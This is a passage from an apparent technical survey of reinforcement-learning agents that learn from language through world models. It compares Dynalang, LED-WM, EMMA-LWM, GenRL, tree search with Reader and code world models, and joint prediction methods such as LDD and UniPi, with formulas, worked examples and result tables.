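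Suppose an agent in a three-room house hears "the book is in the bedroom" and enters the bedroom forty steps later. If its memory has lost the words, the model can at best give a probability of 1/3 to finding the book there, and its surprise at seeing the book is −ln(1/3), or 1.10 nats. If the memory has kept the words and the model has learned what they imply, the probability might be 0.9 and the surprise 0.11. Training to reduce surprise thus favours networks that remember the sentence and connect it to the later image. (The example ignores the 1-nat threshold and treats the book as the only uncertainty.)

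The actor and critic learn purely from imagined rollouts of 15 steps. Writing s for h and z together, Dynalang estimates the return from each imagined state as

R_t = r_t + γ c_t ((1 − λ) V(s_{t+1}) + λ R_{t+1})

where r_t is the predicted reward, c_t indicates whether the model expects the episode to continue, and V is the critic's estimate. On the last imagined step, R is simply V. A λ near 1 relies mostly on the imagined rewards, and a λ near 0 relies mostly on the critic. The critic learns to predict R_t. The actor learns by the same policy gradient as a direct policy, with R_t − V(s_t) as the advantage, plus a small bonus for keeping its choices varied.

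Imagined experience is plentiful. In HomeGrid, a simulated household that Lin and colleagues built, each training batch contains 16 sequences of 256 real steps. Dynalang starts a rollout from each step, producing 61,440 imagined steps per batch.

The actor receives only h and z, not the text, so words can change what the agent does only if the world model encodes information from them in h or z.

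### Instructions as predictions of reward

Dynalang follows an instruction such as "get the bottle" by using a reward predictor whose input includes a memory of the words. Once trained, the predictor predicts a reward of 1 for an imagined rollout in which the agent picks up the bottle and 0 for one in which it picks up papers. The actor learns to follow the instruction because doing so earns imagined reward.

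Lin and colleagues show two rollouts in which a description shaped what the model predicted the agent would find, and the task determined the predicted reward. The description placed the papers and a bottle somewhere in the living room. In one rollout, the model predicted that the papers would be on a table and that the agent would get a reward for picking them up. In the other, it predicted that the bottle would be there and that the agent would get no reward.

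Prediction loses much of its advantage for instructions, though. The model can learn what "get" requires only from rewards, which are as rare for it as for a direct policy. It can still learn "bottle" from other sentences and from seeing bottles, and the actor can use it to practise many times for a reward that the agent has rarely received.

Liu, Huan and colleagues (2025), in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, address this by adding rewards to the imagined rollouts. Their agent, DLLM, has a world model that also predicts a vector representing a sentence that describes each change in the environment. A large language model reads a description of the scene and suggests goals, such as which room to enter. If a predicted sentence is similar enough to a goal, the agent earns extra reward, at most once per goal in each rollout. The reward shrinks as the goal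 becomes familiar, so the agent doesn't keep repeating easy steps. In HomeGrid, DLLM performed 41.8% better than Dynalang, the strongest alternative tested there. However, DLLM needs a program to caption every observation and every change, and such a program is easier to write for a grid game than for a real kitchen.

### Where the text should enter

A model-based agent doesn't have to put language in its world model. It could model only images and give the text to the policy. Lin and colleagues tested this and five other alternatives on the easiest version of Messenger, with DreamerV3 as the base in every case:

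- The world model sees only images, and a recurrent network summarises the text for the policy.
- The world model receives the manual one whole sentence at a time.
- An adapter turns image features into inputs for T5, a pretrained language model, and the world model receives T5's output.
- The image attends to T5's representations of the manual's words, much as in EMMA.
- The image attends to T5 in this way, and T5 also continues to train.
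- Image and text attend to each other.

Dynalang clearly outperformed all six, even though it learned its word representations from scratch and several of the others used a pretrained language model. The comparison with the first design is the most relevant because both agents have a world model and differ mainly in whether that model receives the words as input.

A likely explanation for this result is that Dynalang's model learned to predict from the manual which contact would earn a reward. The actor could then practise touching all three entities in imagination, although the agent had touched only one in the real game. Denser evidence about movement cannot explain the result, because in the easiest version of Messenger the entities stand still and a game lasts at most four steps.

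Lin and colleagues also gave R2D2, a model-free agent, some of the same training signal by training it to reconstruct the image and words it was currently receiving. This made no meaningful difference. The agent that Hermann and colleagues built did benefit greatly from extra prediction tasks, perhaps because one task was to predict the next frame rather than reproduce the current one.

### Pretraining on text alone

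Because a world model learns separately from the actor, it can also learn from data without actions or rewards. Lin and colleagues pretrained Dynalang on text by setting the images and actions to zero and switching off the image, reward and continuation loss terms. The model then learned only to encode each token and predict the next token's representation, which is close to ordinary language modelling.

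The pretraining text came from either Messenger manuals or TinyStories, a collection of two million short children's stories written by GPT-4, with about 500 million tokens in total. The agent then trained on the version of Messenger with moving entities, without first training on the easier version. An agent that learned its word representations during play struggled, while one with ready-made representations from T5 did much better. Pretraining on the manuals closed much of this gap. Pretraining on TinyStories raised the agent's final performance above that of the T5 version, even though the stories are unrelated to the game.

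Lin and colleagues suggest that the agent benefited from learning to predict text before it had to play. It still wrote poorly. Given a story about a rhinoceros who finds an icy hill, it produced "She wanted to climb down the hill" but also "She wanted to own it, but it was too hot". Text pretraining is not unique to world models, since direct policies such as EMMA and robot VLAs can also use pretrained language models. In Dynalang, however, the same network learns from the stories and later predicts frames and rewards.

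The agent's text predictions can also help it speak. In another test, the agent received a question such as "what color is the ball?", had to go and look, and then output the right word at the right moment. It learned this with a vocabulary of 15 tokens but failed with 10,000. When Lin and colleagues trained it to keep its output close to the tokens its world model predicted next, it performed as well with 10,000 tokens as with 15.

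### EMMA-LWM

Dynalang's structure does not connect particular sentences to particular entities. The memory has to compress the whole manual, and the network has to learn which sentence concerns which symbol. When Nguyen and Lee tested a reproduction of Dynalang on unseen Messenger games, it won almost none of them. Two other designs therefore build the matching of sentences to entities into the world model.

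The first, EMMA-LWM, by Zhang and colleagues, treats a game as a long sequence of tokens and learns to continue it. Each step contributes the last action, three tokens for each entity (its symbol, row and column), the reward, and whether the game has ended, which makes 3C + 3 tokens for C entities. Before the model processes an entity's symbol, an attention mechanism modelled on EMMA's finds the sentence that matches the symbol and adds its information about the entity's role and movement. The model then predicts each token from those before it, except the actions, which come from the player.

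Prediction can improve the matching without any reward. Suppose the plane's symbol gives equal weight, γ = 1/3, to each of the three sentences. The model has learned that "running away" implies a retreat on the next step with probability 0.8, and the other two sentences imply one with probability 0.1. If it averages these, it predicts a retreat with probability p = 1/3. The plane retreats. Raising the probability of what happened changes the score of sentence j in proportion to

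γ_j (p_j − p) / p

This is +0.47 for the plane's sentence and −0.23 for each of the others. The real model averages vectors rather than probabilities, but the principle is the same. As with EMMA, learning the matching depends on learning the meaning of the movement words, and vice versa. But every step on which the plane moves provides some evidence, whereas a direct policy gets none until there is a reward.

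Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 recorded games. The players were simple programs, each designed to act randomly, avoid the enemy, run into the enemy, fetch the message, or win. The programs that ran into the enemy are useful because a model trained only on good play would have no examples of what happens when a player touches an enemy.

An ordinary Transformer that could attend freely to the words of the manual predicted unseen games as well as EMMA-LWM in some runs, and as badly as a model with no text in others. It could learn to match the text to the game correctly, but it often settled on accidental patterns. In the training games, for example, the mage never stands still, so a model can predict its movement fairly well without reading about it.

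EMMA-LWM learns only to simulate games. Zhang and colleagues obtained policies by having agents imitate an expert in these simulations, which assumes that an expert is available.

### LED-WM

Nguyen and Lee designed LED-WM to do without an expert. It keeps DreamerV3's recurrent model and training in imagination but replaces the encoder. A frozen T5 encoder turns each sentence of the manual into a vector s_j, and each entity's symbol has a learned vector e_i. The new encoder computes

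q_i = MLP(e_i, D_i), k_j = MLP(s_j), v_j = W s_j

where an MLP is a small neural network and D_i is a record of how the entity has moved. As in EMMA, the encoder compares each query with the keys and puts a weighted sum of the values into the entity's cell on the grid. A convolutional network then turns the grid into the input for the recurrent model.

The main difference from EMMA is D_i. EMMA's query depends only on the symbol, so two planes with different roles get the same query. LED-WM adds a number for each step:

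D = (unit vector from agent to entity) · (unit vector of the entity's last move)

If the plane is now three columns to the right of the agent and four rows above it, the first vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the plane's last move was one cell up, the second vector is (0, 1) and D is 0.8, which means the plane is mostly moving away from the agent. For an entity heading straight for the agent, D is −1. The query can therefore match a fleeing plane to the sentence about the fleeing plane, even when a second plane is chasing the agent.

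This feature is effective, but it gives the model part of the answer. The manuals describe entities as approaching, fleeing or standing still, and Nguyen and Lee built almost the same distinction into the input. LED-WM still has to learn which words correspond to which values of D, but it doesn't have to discover from the frames that movement relative to the agent matters.

LED-WM also removes the decoder, because learning to reconstruct observations made the policy generalise worse. This complicates the argument that frames are a rich source of training. LED-WM still predicts its own next code at every step, but without a decoder nothing forces that code to describe the frame, so the model relies on the reward and continuation predictions to keep useful information in it.

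Removing reconstruction made training slower. To compensate, LED-WM predicts rewards and continuation several steps ahead, using imagined codes. Wins are also rare early in training, so Nguyen and Lee multiply an episode's reward and continuation losses by √(N/n), where N is the number of stored episodes and n is the number with the same total reward. If 4 of 100 stored games are wins, each win counts five times as much. Reconstruction seems to speed up learning in Messenger but also to teach the model things that don't carry over to new games. Without it, scarce rewards become a problem for the world model too.

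### GenRL

All these agents learn language from text that accompanies their experience, but most robot data have no such text. *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent can first learn to predict without language and then learn language from a pretrained model.

Their world model learns from recorded images and actions, with no rewards or captions. They also use InternVideo2, a pretrained network that turns eight frames of video, or a piece of text, into a vector in a shared space. Another network, the connector, learns to turn a video's vector into the sequence of world-model codes for the same eight frames. Given the vector for the text "run", it should produce codes for a running robot.

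In practice, the vector for a text and the vector for a matching video are some distance apart. Mazzaglia and colleagues therefore train another network, the aligner, to recover video vectors from noisy copies. When the agent receives a prompt, the aligner treats the text vector as a noisy video vector and moves it to where a matching video's vector would be. This training requires no captions for the robot's own data.

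The prompt then produces a target sequence of codes. The actor trains in imagination and is rewarded for how closely its imagined states resemble the target states. A robot lying on the ground may need more than eight frames to stand up, so GenRL first finds the point in the rollout that best matches the start of the target and compares the sequences from there.

On 14 simulated tasks covered by the recorded data, such as making a four-legged robot run or opening a microwave, GenRL averaged 0.80 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is expert behaviour. The best model-free method with the same video-language network averaged 0.41. Another world-model agent, which translated codes into video-language vectors instead of the reverse, averaged 0.70. Most of GenRL's advantage over model-free learning therefore came from having a world model, and a smaller part came from how it connects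 that model to language.

GenRL can learn a new task without access to its original data by starting its rollouts from random codes. Performance across 35 tasks fell only slightly, and training often took less than 30 minutes. However, the world model must already have been trained on sufficiently varied behaviour, and results depend on how the user words the prompt. Users can check a prompt in advance by decoding its target into images. The prompt can also only specify a goal. It changes the reward but not the predicted dynamics, so GenRL can't use a sentence about a slippery floor to predict how the agent will move.

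### One sentence, many policies

Zhang and colleagues are interested in such sentences because they give people control over agents. As with the robot's household tasks, a correction to one shared model can reach every policy that depends on it. An ordinary world model is difficult to correct because it changes only in response to observations. Someone would have to let the robot slide around on the real floor or, in Messenger, draw a series of grids showing what the agent should expect. A person can correct a language-conditioned model with one sentence, and the agent can then re-optimise each policy on new rollouts.

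A supervisor can also check the model's predictions before the agent acts. In Zhang and colleagues' proposal, the agent generates a rollout as a plan for the supervisor to review. If the plan shows an enemy as harmless, the supervisor can correct the model with a description, as well as correcting the actions. They simulated this with untrained agents that had no access to the new games and received the manual as the supervisor's description. After imitating an expert inside their models, agents with EMMA-LWM earned three to four times as much reward on the hardest games as agents whose model did not use text.

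A mistake in a shared model also affects every policy trained on its rollouts. If the model learns the wrong meaning of "slippery", those policies will all be wrong in the same way, and the rollouts themselves will not reveal the error. A supervisor might notice it in the plans, provided that it shows up in the ones they review.

Nguyen and Lee tested re-optimisation without an expert. For each new game, LED-WM used the first frame and the manual to simulate 60 games and estimate how well its policy would do. If the estimate was low, the policy trained further on simulated games for 2,000 updates. The gains were small, even in the hardest version of Messenger, where the policy's average score was below 0 and had plenty of room to improve. One likely reason is that the policy relies on the world model to interpret the manual, so when the model matches a sentence to the wrong entity, the simulated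 games contain the same error.

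## The case for searching a model before each action

Dynalang and LED-WM use a world model to train a policy, which then chooses actions without looking ahead. Supporters of search at decision time think this gives up the model just when it would be most useful. A policy has to cover every situation the agent might meet, and it may choose poorly in those that were rare in training. An agent that keeps the model can simulate several courses of action from its current situation and take the first step of the best one, even if no policy has learned to favour that step.

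Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) support this position in *World Action Planner* with two theorems about planning and imitation. They assume a set of tasks that share the same dynamics but have different rewards, and give each learner K training episodes to divide among them. The planner learns about the shared dynamics from every transition, so its error on each task shrinks roughly as 1/√K, regardless of the number of tasks. A demonstrated action gives the imitator information only about that action's own task. In the worst case, the imitator's average error is therefore proportional to the number of tasks divided by K, so a hundred times as many tasks require a hundred times as many demonstrations for the same error. Because the planner's error falls more slowly as K grows, it is lower than the imitator's only when there are many tasks. The planner must also be able to judge success on a task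 it has never seen, because it loses its advantage if it has to learn each task's reward separately.

The other theorem concerns what a policy can represent. Zhang, Huang and Du construct a family of tasks with a simple reward function, in which the best action switches back and forth many times as the task varies. A policy that scores actions with a low-degree polynomial cannot reproduce this pattern, however much data it has. A planner only has to learn the simple reward and can compute the best action once it is given the task. Large neural networks are far more flexible than low-degree polynomials, so this result is weak evidence about how robot policies fail in practice.

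### Monte Carlo tree search

An agent with five possible moves has nearly ten million ways to make ten moves in a row, too many to compare before each step. Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on the promising ones. It builds a tree with the current state at the root and actions as branches, and repeats four phases:

- Selection: follow the highest-scoring action from each state until there is one the search has not tried.
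- Expansion: use the model to predict where that action leads, and add the new state to the tree.
- Simulation: play on from there in the model, often at random, to see how the game ends.
- Backpropagation: update the average result of every action along the path.

A common score for action a in state s is

Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

where Q is the average result so far, N(s) and N(s, a) count visits to the state and uses of the action, and c sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried.

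In the RTFM game from earlier, the player must beat the fire goblin with the fanatical sword. Suppose the player stands between the sword and the useless hammer, the monsters stay still, and the player will fight either the goblin or the bat after picking up a weapon. With c = 1, the first six rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Score of hammer | Score of sword | Sequence tried | Result | Average for sword |
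|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | hammer, goblin | −1 | – |
| 2 | – | untried | sword, bat | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.17 | −0.17 | sword, goblin | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.74 | sword, bat | −1 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.35 | sword, goblin | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.63 | sword, goblin | 1 | 0.20 |

After two rounds the weapons look equally bad, because the random simulation sent the player with the sword to the bat. In round 3 the search breaks the tie at random and finds the win. By round 5 it has tried both fights with the sword and starts to choose the goblin more often, so the sword's average climbs towards 1. The hammer's score also rises slowly while it goes untried, so the search will eventually try it again. When the budget runs out, the player takes the weapon with the better average (or, in some versions, more visits) and searches again from the new state.

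The search itself involves no language, but the model must predict the results of 1 and −1 from the goal and the document.

### Search with the game's own code

An agent can also use text to guide the search without changing the model. Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014), in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, did this for Civilization II, a strategy game about building cities and armies. Their agent used copies of an open-source version of the game as its world model instead of learning one. Before each turn, it simulated 500 continuations of 20 turns each and compared the two players' scores at the end.

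A player has about 18 units with 15 possible actions each, or some 10²¹ combinations per turn. Branavan and colleagues therefore treated the units as independent. Instead of building a search tree, they trained a small network during the simulations to estimate the value of each action, so a good result from irrigating one field raised the estimate for similar fields. The agent discarded the network after every turn and trained a new one. Keeping it did not help, possibly because new technologies change the game. This fits the case for search, since an estimate that only has to be right about the present situation can be simpler and needs fewer simulations.

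The text is the game's official manual, which has 2,083 sentences of rules and advice. For each candidate action, the network picks the most relevant sentence and labels each word as describing an action, a state or neither. It then combines these words with features of the game. The network learns only from the simulated scores. If simulations in which settlers irrigate end with high scores, it strengthens the link between that action and the word "irrigate".

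| Agent | Games won within 100 turns |
|---|---|
| No text, linear value estimate | 17.3% |
| No text, network | 26.1% |
| Manual with its words shuffled | 40.3% |
| Manual | 53.7% |

The shuffled manual gives no usable advice, but the agent that received it had a network as large as that of the agent with the real manual. About half of the 27.6-point gain over the best agent without text therefore came from the larger network, and the other half came from the manual's content. In games played to the end, the agent with the real manual won 65.4%, compared with 31.5% for the best agent without text.

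The advice mattered mostly at the start. An agent that used the manual for only the first 50 turns won 53.3% of its games. The manual was the same in every game, and the simulator already contained all the rules. With the text, the agent did not have to discover good moves by trial and error. This makes the game an easier test of grounding than RTFM, where a player who cannot read cannot know which weapon works.

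### Planning inside a network

Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2017), in *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built planning into the agent's network. They started from value iteration, a method that gives every state a value of 0 and then repeats the update

V(s) ← max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) [r + γ V(s′)]

where the sum runs over possible next states. On a grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and γ = 0.8, the first pass gives the cells beside the exit a value of 1, the second gives cells two steps away 0.8, and the third gives cells three steps away 0.64.

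Their agent replaces T and r with small convolutional networks that perform something like this update on every cell at once. It represents each entity with two vectors, one learned for its symbol and one computed from a crowd worker's description, such as "Red scorpion that moves up and down". The agent can use what it learned about words in a new game even if all the symbols are new. After a few passes (one or three worked best), it adds the values from an ordinary model-free network, which is meant to cover the longer term.

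Narasimhan and colleagues trained agents on one game and then let them continue learning on another. The table gives the average reward on the second game.

| Training game and new game | Model-free, no text | Model-free, text | Planning, no text | Planning, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends & Enemies, then a faster version | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| Friends & Enemies, then Freeway | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
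| Bomberman, then Boulderchase | 7.30 | 7.92 | 9.84 | 11.17 |

The planning layers helped more than the text did. In the first and third rows, text also helped considerably more when the agent had planning layers, as expected if descriptions of how things move are most useful to an agent that plans. However, reward was the only training signal, and no part of the network learned to predict the next state. The approach is therefore closer to a model-free agent with a planner-like architecture, although Narasimhan and colleagues call it model-based.

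*Look Before You Leap* (2018) also combined model-free and model-based learning for agents that follow written directions through a building. Looking ahead suits this task because directions often mention landmarks that the agent can't see until it moves.

### Reader

In *Reader*, Dainese, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) searched a model that had learned to predict from text, which neither Branavan and colleagues nor Narasimhan and colleagues had done. The agent, also called Reader, learns a model of the game RTFM and runs 400 simulations of tree search in it before every step.

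The monsters move partly at random, so one action can have several outcomes. Reader handles this with an encoder that compresses the change between two consecutive grids into a pair of codes, each from a set of 32. A transition network learns how probable each pair is, given the current grid and the player's action, and a decoder turns the codes back into a grid. The search tree therefore has nodes where the search chooses an action and nodes where the model samples an outcome.

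Another network takes the manual and the goal and predicts whether the game has ended in a win or a loss. Dainese, Marttinen and Ilin adapted it from txt2π, the direct policy that Zhong and colleagues designed for RTFM, so both agents process the text with much the same architecture. Reader uses this architecture only to classify an outcome that has already occurred, rather than to choose actions as txt2π does.

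They tested eight versions of the game, four of which are in the table below. "Fixed" means template sentences in a fixed order, and "varied" means crowd workers' sentences in random order. The table also includes results from *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026), which tested HRLLI, a newer model-free agent, on the same versions. HRLLI picks one sentence from the document, acts on it for ten steps and then picks again. Because rewards are rare, it also learns to predict them, but it doesn't predict future states or search.

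| Version | txt2π, 1 million frames | txt2π, 100 million frames | Reader, 1 million | HRLLI, 1 million | Search with the real game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monster, fixed | 38% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| One monster, varied | 42% | 50% | 63% | 79% | 97% |
| Two monsters, fixed | 9% | 24% | 50% | 60% | 83% |
| Two monsters, varied | 8% | 24% | 24% | 29% | 83% |

Reader did as well as or better than txt2π with a hundredth of the experience, although txt2π trained in this comparison without the series of easier games that had helped it before. Reader also learned from recorded games, half of them played by a tree search with access to the real game. The tree search recordings were probably not a decisive advantage, because Reader did slightly better when random play made up three quarters of the recordings.

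The right-hand column shows how well search can perform with a perfect model. With two monsters, varied sentences cut Reader's win rate from 50% to 24%, about what a player gets by choosing a weapon and a monster at random. Only the text differs between the two versions, so the failure must lie in how Reader interprets it, which more simulations would not fix.

HRLLI's results further weaken the case for search. With the same amount of experience, HRLLI matched or beat Reader in every version of RTFM, which suggests that finding the relevant sentence matters more there than looking ahead. However, people can inspect Reader's plans. When Dainese, Marttinen and Ilin gave it the same grid and manual with two different goals, they could see the planned path change to the other weapon and monster. But search takes time before every action, and Nguyen and Lee designed LED-WM without assuming that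 a task allows for the delay.

### Simulators written as programs

A language model can also read the description once and write the simulator as code. Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, call the result a code world model, a Python program with a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode has ended. A planner can call this function thousands of times with little compute, whereas calling the language model that often would be far too slow.

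The developer needs a small set of recorded transitions to test the simulator program. The program's accuracy is the share of next states, rewards and episode endings that it predicts exactly. Language models can also write policies as programs, but a simulator is easier to check because the recordings don't have to show good play.

The first version of a program usually contains mistakes, so Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues also use tree search to write it. Each node is a program, scored by its accuracy. Each action writes a new continuation of a partial program, improves a program using a transition it got wrong, or fixes one that crashes. A separate search then uses the finished program to choose the agent's moves.

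They tested the method on a simplified version of RTFM. In the table, a return of 0 corresponds to random play, and a return of 1 corresponds to the same planner using the real game.

| Language model | Calls to the language model | Accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50 | 58% | −0.11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 71% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 100% | 1.00 |

The planner matched the real game only when the program was perfect, partly because wins and losses are rare in the recordings. A program can be right about nearly every ordinary step but wrong about what counts as a win, which leaves the planner without a goal.

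The simplification removed most of what makes RTFM hard for other agents. The monsters stood still, because the method assumes that an action always has the same result. The manual was also the same in every episode, so the program could list which weapon beats which monster. The experiment shows that a language model can turn one description into a correct simulator, but it doesn't show that the program could handle a new document in each game. The program could in principle take the manual as an input, but it would then need a way to interpret varied sentences. Both language models date from 2024, and current ones write much better code, so perfect programs should now be easier to obtain. The method would still need a written description and a fully visible state, which a robot in a kitchen rarely has.

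### Search on top of robot policies

Robot actions are continuous, so a search tree cannot have a branch for each one. Neary, Younis and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search*, use a VLA to narrow the choice. They first collect thousands of action chunks from the VLA. At each state in the tree, the VLA predicts a chunk from the image and instruction, and the search samples a few chunks from the collection, mostly ones similar to the prediction. The VLA then plays out the rest of the attempt in simulation. The search stops as soon as it finds a sequence that completes the task.

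On LIBERO, the simulated household benchmark, this search raised success by up to 67 percentage points over the VLA alone. Evidently, good actions were available to the VLA that it failed to choose. However, Neary and colleagues gave the search an accurate simulator of the test environment, so a plan that worked in the search was likely to work in the test. They left learned models for later work.

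Zhang, Huang and Du's World Action Planner uses a learned video generator as its model. The generator receives the robot's planned movement as drawn skeletons, one per frame, and predicts how that movement will change the scene. A separate vision-language model turns the language instruction into a sequence of simple actions, such as moving to a point or grasping.

The search then has two stages. In the first, the video generator shows the predicted outcome of the proposed plan, and the vision-language model checks it for mistakes. If the gripper is about to hit the rim of a basket, for example, the vision-language model raises the target point. In the second, the system tries a grid of nearby target points and predicts what would follow from each, including the grasp that an existing policy would attempt. The vision-language model picks the point whose predicted final image is best.

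Zhang, Huang and Du report that the system outperformed leading robot policies on chains of tasks, rearranged objects and real-robot tasks without demonstrations. They also derive a bound on how far the chosen action falls short of the best one. One term in the bound shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of candidates and d is the number of dimensions searched. Halving that term takes 8 times as many candidates when searching over a target point in three dimensions, but would take 2⁵⁶ times as many for a chunk of eight actions with seven numbers each. This is why the system searches over target points. The bound also includes the errors of the video generator and the vision-language model, which extra candidates do not reduce.

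### When the model is wrong

Opponents argue that search makes model errors more harmful. Search tends to pick overrated actions, as supporters of direct policies also point out, and this tendency grows with the number of candidates. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten estimates for equally good actions is on average 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the highest of a thousand is 3.2 too high. Errors also build up over time. A model that is right about each step 95% of the time is right about two steps in a row 90% of the time, but about fifteen in a row only 46% of the time. The strong results of Branavan and colleagues and of Neary and colleagues do not refute this objection, since their simulators were accurate.

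Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with World Models*, reply that training on imagined experience is the greater danger, because the policy and its value estimates then absorb the model's errors. Their method, QWM, trains the policy and a critic only on real transitions. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. QWM uses the world model only to compare actions that the policy proposes. A bad prediction can still lead to a bad action, but the critic learns from the real outcome.

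QWM also limits how much the search relies on the model. It scores each proposed action as

½ [Q(s, a) + r + λ V(s′)]

where s′ is the predicted next state. V(s′) is computed in the same way from the critic's estimates and the states predicted after s′. Searches two steps deep generally worked best, with λ around 0.2. In these experiments r was 0 until the task was complete, and the model did not predict it. Working through the formula with these settings gives the critic's estimate for the current action a weight of 0.5, its estimates one step ahead 0.05 and those two steps ahead 0.01. The imagined future thus makes up about a tenth of the total weight and probably matters most when the critic rates several actions almost equally.

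Even so, the search helped when Dong and colleagues added it to EXPO, a strong model-free method. Robot arms learned three simulated tasks faster, and the gain was particularly large on the task of assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it. The search worked best when the robot used it both to collect experience and in the final tests. Considering too many candidate actions sometimes made results worse, which is consistent with the objection.

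These experiments involve almost no language, and QWM's solution is less convincing for errors in interpreting text because it depends on a critic that has already learned from real outcomes in the same task. In RTFM, every game comes with a new document and ends at the first fight, so a player who misreads the document has no chance to correct the mistake. If the model wrongly predicts that the hammer beats the goblin, a better search will make the player more likely to pick up the hammer.

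## The case for predicting the future and the action together

An agent that searches a model depends on the model's predictions every time it acts. Supporters of joint prediction argue that training one network both to predict the future and to choose actions directly lets an agent learn from predicting without depending on its predictions when it acts. They therefore see the choice between the model-free and model-based approaches as partly a false one. Hermann and colleagues' agent, which learned words only once it also had prediction tasks, was an early example of joint prediction.

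Hong and Ren (2026), in *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation*, put the point formally. A model f produces some output y from the history h and the text l, and a second step q turns y into an action:

π(a | h, l) = Σ q(a | y, h, l) f(y | h, l)

where the sum runs over possible outputs. In a VLA, y can be the action itself. In other robot models it is a video plan, or a block of video frames and actions. All of these models are therefore policies. The formula doesn't settle much, though, because f can include any planning procedure, so an agent that runs a tree search fits it too. The agents differ in how they learn f and in what else they can do with it.

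### Language Dynamics Distillation

In *Improving Policy Learning via Language Dynamics Distillation*, Zhong, Mu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to games with text. Their method, LDD, starts from recordings of competent play that include the observations and the text but not the player's actions. Such recordings are often easy to get, since people already post videos of themselves playing.

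The network has a shared trunk, which turns observations and text into features, and three heads, which output the next observation, the action and a value estimate. In the first phase, it learns only to predict the next observation, and LDD keeps a frozen copy as a teacher. In the second phase, the network plays for reward, starting from the pretrained parameters, and minimises

−J_π + α_V J_V + α_d ‖f_teacher(s) − f(s)‖

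J_π is the expected reward, and J_V is the error of the value estimate. The last term is the distance between the teacher's features and the network's own, and it helps the network retain what it learned about words. The finished agent needs only the trunk and the action head, so it is a direct policy.

The prediction head learns what happens when a competent player is in control, because it doesn't receive the action as an input. In Messenger, that includes where the courier goes next. To predict that the courier will step towards the plane, the network has to infer from the manual that the plane has the message. Nearly every step of expert play therefore provides evidence about the entities' roles, whereas a world model that receives the action learns about roles mainly when the courier touches another entity.

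Zhong and colleagues compared LDD with reinforcement learning from scratch and with three other ways of using prior data. LDD performed best in all five environments.

| Environment | Recordings | Notes on the result |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack (exploring a dungeon) | 100,000 games by people | Highest score |
| Touchdown (following directions through city streets) | 6,500 routes by people | Highest win rate, but below 25%; matching the teacher's features was essential |
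| ALFWorld (household tasks in text form) | 21,000 solutions by a planning program | Highest win rate, but below 30% |
| RTFM, easiest stage | 10,000 games by a trained agent | Highest win rate, with large differences between runs |
| Messenger with moving entities | 10,000 games by a trained agent | Highest reward, but below 0; starting from the pretrained parameters was essential |

Language contributed to these gains. When Zhong and colleagues removed NetHack's messages or Touchdown's captions from the prediction phase only, the final agents did worse. But the recordings for RTFM and Messenger came from agents that had already learned those games, and the Messenger agent had first trained on the easier version. LDD is therefore more useful when recordings of good play already exist.

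### UniPi

LDD discards its predictions once training is over. UniPi, the system that Du and colleagues built around a text-guided video generator, acts on them.

UniPi's generator gradually turns random noise into a video of the task, guided by the current camera image and an encoding of the instruction. Ordinary text-to-video models let the scene change from frame to frame, which would make the plan unusable, so UniPi supplies the current image alongside every frame it generates. It first produces a few widely spaced frames and then fills in the gaps. The inverse dynamics model infers the actions from the finished video, and the robot carries them all out without checking the camera again.

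The inverse dynamics model doesn't take the instruction as input, so the instruction affects the robot's movements only through the video. The model can also be trained separately, on a small set of clumsy movements from a simulator, because it only has to learn which movement leads from one image to another.

Du and colleagues tested UniPi on instructions such as putting a red block to the right of a cyan one. The blocks start out white, so the robot must first dip one in the correct bowl to colour it. The generator trained on 200,000 videos, and 30% of the instructions appeared only in the test.

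| Agent | Placing, known orders | Placing, new orders | Relations, known orders | Relations, new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates actions from images | 9.4% | 9.7% | 11.9% | 7.3% |
| Generates actions by diffusion | 9.0% | 12.5% | 11.2% | 9.6% |
| UniPi | 59.1% | 60.1% | 53.2% | 46.1% |

The second agent also uses diffusion but generates actions instead of frames, so the comparison supports planning in video. However, that agent had no pretrained vision-language model, so the gap is weak evidence about current vision-language-action models (VLAs). UniPi also depended heavily on keeping its generated video consistent with the scene. Without the current image as an input, its success at placing blocks fell to 13.2%.

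A video generator can learn from videos that contain no robots. Du and colleagues pretrained one version on 14 million captioned videos and a large collection of images before training it on robot clips. The pretraining raised the share of generated videos judged successful from 72.6% to 77.1%. A classifier judged success from the last frame of each video, and no robot carried out the plans.

### How a world action model learns

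UniPi's generator never learns which frames its inverse dynamics model can turn into good actions. World action models (WAMs) instead usually train video and action prediction together. Most start from a video generator already trained on captioned web video. In such a generator, a compressor turns the frames into smaller arrays of numbers, or latents, and a large Transformer learns to recover these latents from noise. A text encoder turns the caption into vectors that the Transformer attends to. To make a WAM, developers add inputs and outputs for actions and replace the caption with the robot's instruction, so the instruction enters through a channel the generator has already learned to use.

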